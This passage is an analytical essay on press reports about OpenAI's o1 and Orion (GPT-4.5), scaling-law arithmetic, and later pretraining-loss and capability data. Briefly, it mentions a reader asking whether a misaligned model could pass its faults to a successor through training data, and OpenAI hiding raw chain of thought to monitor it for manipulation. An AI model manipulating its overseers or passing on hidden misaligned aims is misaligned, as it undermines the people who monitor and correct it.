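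Soto's summary also included a claim that The Information did not report, that Strawberry could solve complex problems on the first try "without hallucinations". The phrase came from the excerpts below the summary, where Alex Graveley, who ran a startup called Minion AI, invited readers to imagine a model without hallucinations that gets a logic puzzle right the first time. Graveley did not work at OpenAI and was talking about what better training data might achieve. The Information itself reported only that such data could reduce errors. The claim was also false as a description of the product, since o1-preview got most AIME problems wrong on a single attempt.

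### How AI safety readers used the reports

Many LessWrong users follow AI safety closely, and Soto's post was the easiest way for those without a subscription to learn what the articles contained. Users disagreed about how much the news should change their expectations. One commenter called it the biggest reason in many months to expect powerful AI sooner. The worry was that a company could run a costly model internally, use it to build a better successor, and make rapid progress that the public couldn't see.

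Another commenter saw little new in the articles. This skeptic argued that AI companies were already known to be experimenting with synthetic data, that whether a problem counts as "unseen" depends on the definition, and that a rival model could already solve the word puzzle OpenAI employees had used to show off Strawberry. A third commenter replied that outsiders had known about the experiments but not that they were succeeding. This commenter read too much into the report, which said that OpenAI was using Strawberry's output to train Orion. It didn't say whether this improved Orion. The skeptic was right that the articles proved little, but the scores OpenAI published two weeks later showed a much larger advance than the skeptic had expected.

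One reader asked whether a misaligned Strawberry, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could pass its faults on to Orion, the next model, through the training data. It was a good question, and early reporting made it possible to ask it before Orion was finished, but only people inside OpenAI could look for an answer.

The August articles gave outsiders 16 days' notice of the release, and Reuters had given them two months. In that time they could revise their forecasts, question the company, or prepare tests to run on the first day, but they couldn't measure the model itself. According to Soto's excerpts, OpenAI had developed a way to give models more time on each question, but readers couldn't know how much the extra time would improve accuracy until OpenAI published its charts. They also couldn't tell whether the model would follow its safety rules. On one of OpenAI's hardest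 tests of how well a model resists attempts to bypass those rules, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 22.

Even after releasing o1, OpenAI kept the model's raw chain of thought hidden and showed users a summary written by the model. It said it wanted to be able to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make its thoughts presentable. It also cited competitive advantage. Efrati and Anissa Gardizy focused on that reason in The Information on September 17, describing the secrecy as a way to stop rivals from copying OpenAI's best work.

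## Was it right that the gains from scaling were slowing?

On November 9, 2024, while OpenAI was still presenting o1 as a breakthrough, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati published an exclusive in The Information headlined *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. They reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had disappointed some of the people working on it. Within days people were repeating the story as news that AI had "hit a wall", a much bigger claim than the reporters had made.

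### What the article claimed

The article opened by reporting that more and more people were using ChatGPT, but that improvement in the language models underneath it "appears to be slowing down". OpenAI was developing new techniques to make up for this, and Google was also changing its approach after similar difficulties.

The details about Orion were behind the paywall, but TechCrunch summarized them the same day. Employees who had tested Orion found that it improved on OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It might not be reliably better at some tasks, such as coding. New training text was running short, so OpenAI had created a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models. The remedies included synthetic data and more post-training, alongside the work on reasoning models.

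The Information then reported that Google's Gemini had improved less than some of the company's leaders hoped, despite more data and computing power. Reuters reported on November 11 that Sutskever, who by then had his own company, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Two days later Bloomberg described similar trouble at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of these reporters may have spoken to the same people, so the stories may not be fully independent. But Sutskever spoke on the record, and few people had done more to persuade OpenAI to pursue scaling.

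None of this amounts to a wall. The testers thought Orion was an improvement, and the complaint was only about pretraining.

### Smaller gains are what a scaling law predicts

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power. A common form is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text, and C is the computing power used in training. L0 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because some text is unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the error that training can remove, and b, a small positive number, sets how quickly that error falls as computing power increases.

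Suppose that b is 0.05 and the removable part of the error is 0.50. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it to 0.446. Another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.397, and a third to 0.354. The gains are 0.054, 0.048 and 0.043, so they shrink even though the law holds perfectly. The gain per unit of added computing power shrinks much faster. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as much computing power as the first and reduces the error by slightly less, so each added unit achieves about an eleventh as much.

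A smaller gain from Orion would therefore not show that the law had failed. Showing that would require comparing Orion's error with the value the law predicted for the computing power OpenAI used. The testers were judging how well the model did its work, which the law doesn't cover. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, which summarizes a discussion with the team that built the model, explains that even a small fall in error can greatly change what a model can do. But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which level of error.

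### The replies in 2024

Altman replied on X within a week that "there is no wall". Other OpenAI employees pointed to o1 as a second way to scale. That was a fair answer to anyone who thought AI progress was over, but it did not contradict The Information, which had reported that OpenAI was shifting its effort toward this second approach because pretraining was producing smaller gains.

Marcus, the critic who had urged calm about Q*, took the article as vindication. He had published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and he now wrote that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. In one sense this had always been true, since the formula implies diminishing returns from the first day of training, so his claim was interesting only if other methods couldn't make up for the slowing gains.

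SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, disagreed in December 2024, arguing that the companies were still scaling successfully and that outsiders misread the absence of big new models. Its main example was Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that many people assumed had failed because Anthropic never released it. According to SemiAnalysis, the model had turned out well, but Anthropic found it more useful for generating training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run. If that is right, a large pretraining run can succeed without giving the company an impressive new model to sell.

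### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, to a lukewarm reception. Many users liked its writing and knowledge, but it was slow, and developers paid $75 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Altman had warned that it was a giant, expensive model that wouldn't crush benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI reported 38% for GPT-4.5, somewhat better than GPT-4o's 31% but far behind the 61% that reasoning training had already achieved in o3-mini, a small model.

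The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which can be used to check the comparison with GPT-3. The scores below come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. InstructGPT stands in for GPT-3 because it was a post-trained version of that model.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | No | 104.6 |
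| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o (last 2024 version) | November 2024 | No | 129.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 |

GPT-4 gained about 21 points over InstructGPT in 14 months. GPT-4.5 gained 11 over GPT-4 in almost two years, and only 7 over the latest GPT-4o. The uncertainty is large (GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 133), and a point may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale. Even so, the scores agree with what the testers told The Information, which was that Orion improved on its predecessors, but by less than the previous step.

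In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a cheaper model with almost the same score as GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that summer.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Benchmarks mix the effects of pretraining with the effects of everything that comes after it. In November 2024 only the companies could separate the two, because they did not publish their models' prediction error. OpenAI published its models' prediction error two years later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use prediction error to compare models and agree on shared safety standards. He admitted that competitors would be able to tell from the figures where OpenAI stood.

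The measure is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the negative logarithms would be 0.11 and 2.30, and their average 1.20.

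Reversing the logarithm turns a score back into a typical probability, e^(−L), which is 30% in that example. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki also discussed mathematics results from a model he did not name, which scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. (They are geometric averages, so they don't mean that GPT-4 guessed 40% of tokens correctly.) The score improved by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the unnamed model, nearly twice as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

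In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined data from OpenAI. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

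The first line makes progress look steadier than it was. At 0.022 a year, the total fall over roughly four years is a little under 0.09, and GPT-4 accounted for 0.08 of that by March 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also saw little difference in pretraining on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which he put about level with the much later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement began again with GPT-5.3.

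This is the best published evidence on whether The Information's story was right, and it is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4, for longer than most readers would have guessed in November 2024. But Orion, the model at the center of the story, was the one clear advance in that period.

### Why did pretraining stall?

One explanation is that the method had reached a limit. The shortage of good text supports this, and so do the reports of trouble at Google and Anthropic, because three companies are unlikely to have made the same mistake in the same year. But GPT-4.5 is hard to reconcile with a firm limit, since a larger pretraining run did reduce the error. The fall in error in 2026 is even harder to reconcile with one. If computing power grows at a steady percentage each year, the formula predicts that the error will fall more and more slowly, so a sevenfold acceleration would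 need a sudden jump in computing power, better training methods or data, or some combination of these.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, blames OpenAI instead. gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then improved quickly by applying two years of accumulated research with the greater computing power it had by then. gw cites Brockman, who described a model from that month, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out. The explanation fits the timing well, though gw presents it as the leading explanation and does not claim to have proved it.

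GPT-4.5 suggests that cost also mattered. OpenAI had a model with better pretraining in early 2025, then spent most of a year releasing models that scored close to GPT-4 on this measure. The most likely reason is that a smaller base model with heavy post-training was much cheaper to run and just as good or better on most tests. If so, part of the flat stretch reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell, as SemiAnalysis had argued about Anthropic.

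Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which could settle the question. OpenAI's chart plots them by date, so a year in which the company trained only small models looks the same as a year in which large ones disappointed. I wouldn't put numbers on how likely each explanation is, but the 2026 results make a permanent limit the weakest of them.

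The scores may also be misleading. Mowshowitz passes on a concern about tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the scores for the change. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. If the new one produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could therefore have made the stall after GPT-4 look worse than it was. It would not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

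The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Because the test consists entirely of code, a company that put more code into its training data would get a better score without necessarily improving the model's predictions of anything else. Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The error falls over time there too, but companies' scores are hard to compare when they use different test texts.

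### Overall progress sped up

Pretraining error does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that it is independent of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. That 22-point gain is larger than the one from InstructGPT to GPT-4.

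Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, before The Information reported a slowdown. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this ironic, but the two findings are compatible, because The Information's report was about pretraining and Epoch's index measures finished models. The April date may be wrong. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024, so reasoning models can't have caused a change in April. METR's measure, based on how long a task a model can complete, puts the change in October, which fits better.

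A later and more careful analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

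The speed-up also wasn't industry-wide at first. On the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist later split the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that each company got a single boost when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic began later.

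That would make the first half of The Information's headline, about OpenAI's change of strategy, more important than the second half, about the slowdown. But better pretraining still matters a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that had equally good pretraining. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, post-training could keep AI improving through a stall like OpenAI's, but considerably more slowly than if a company improved both pretraining and post-training.
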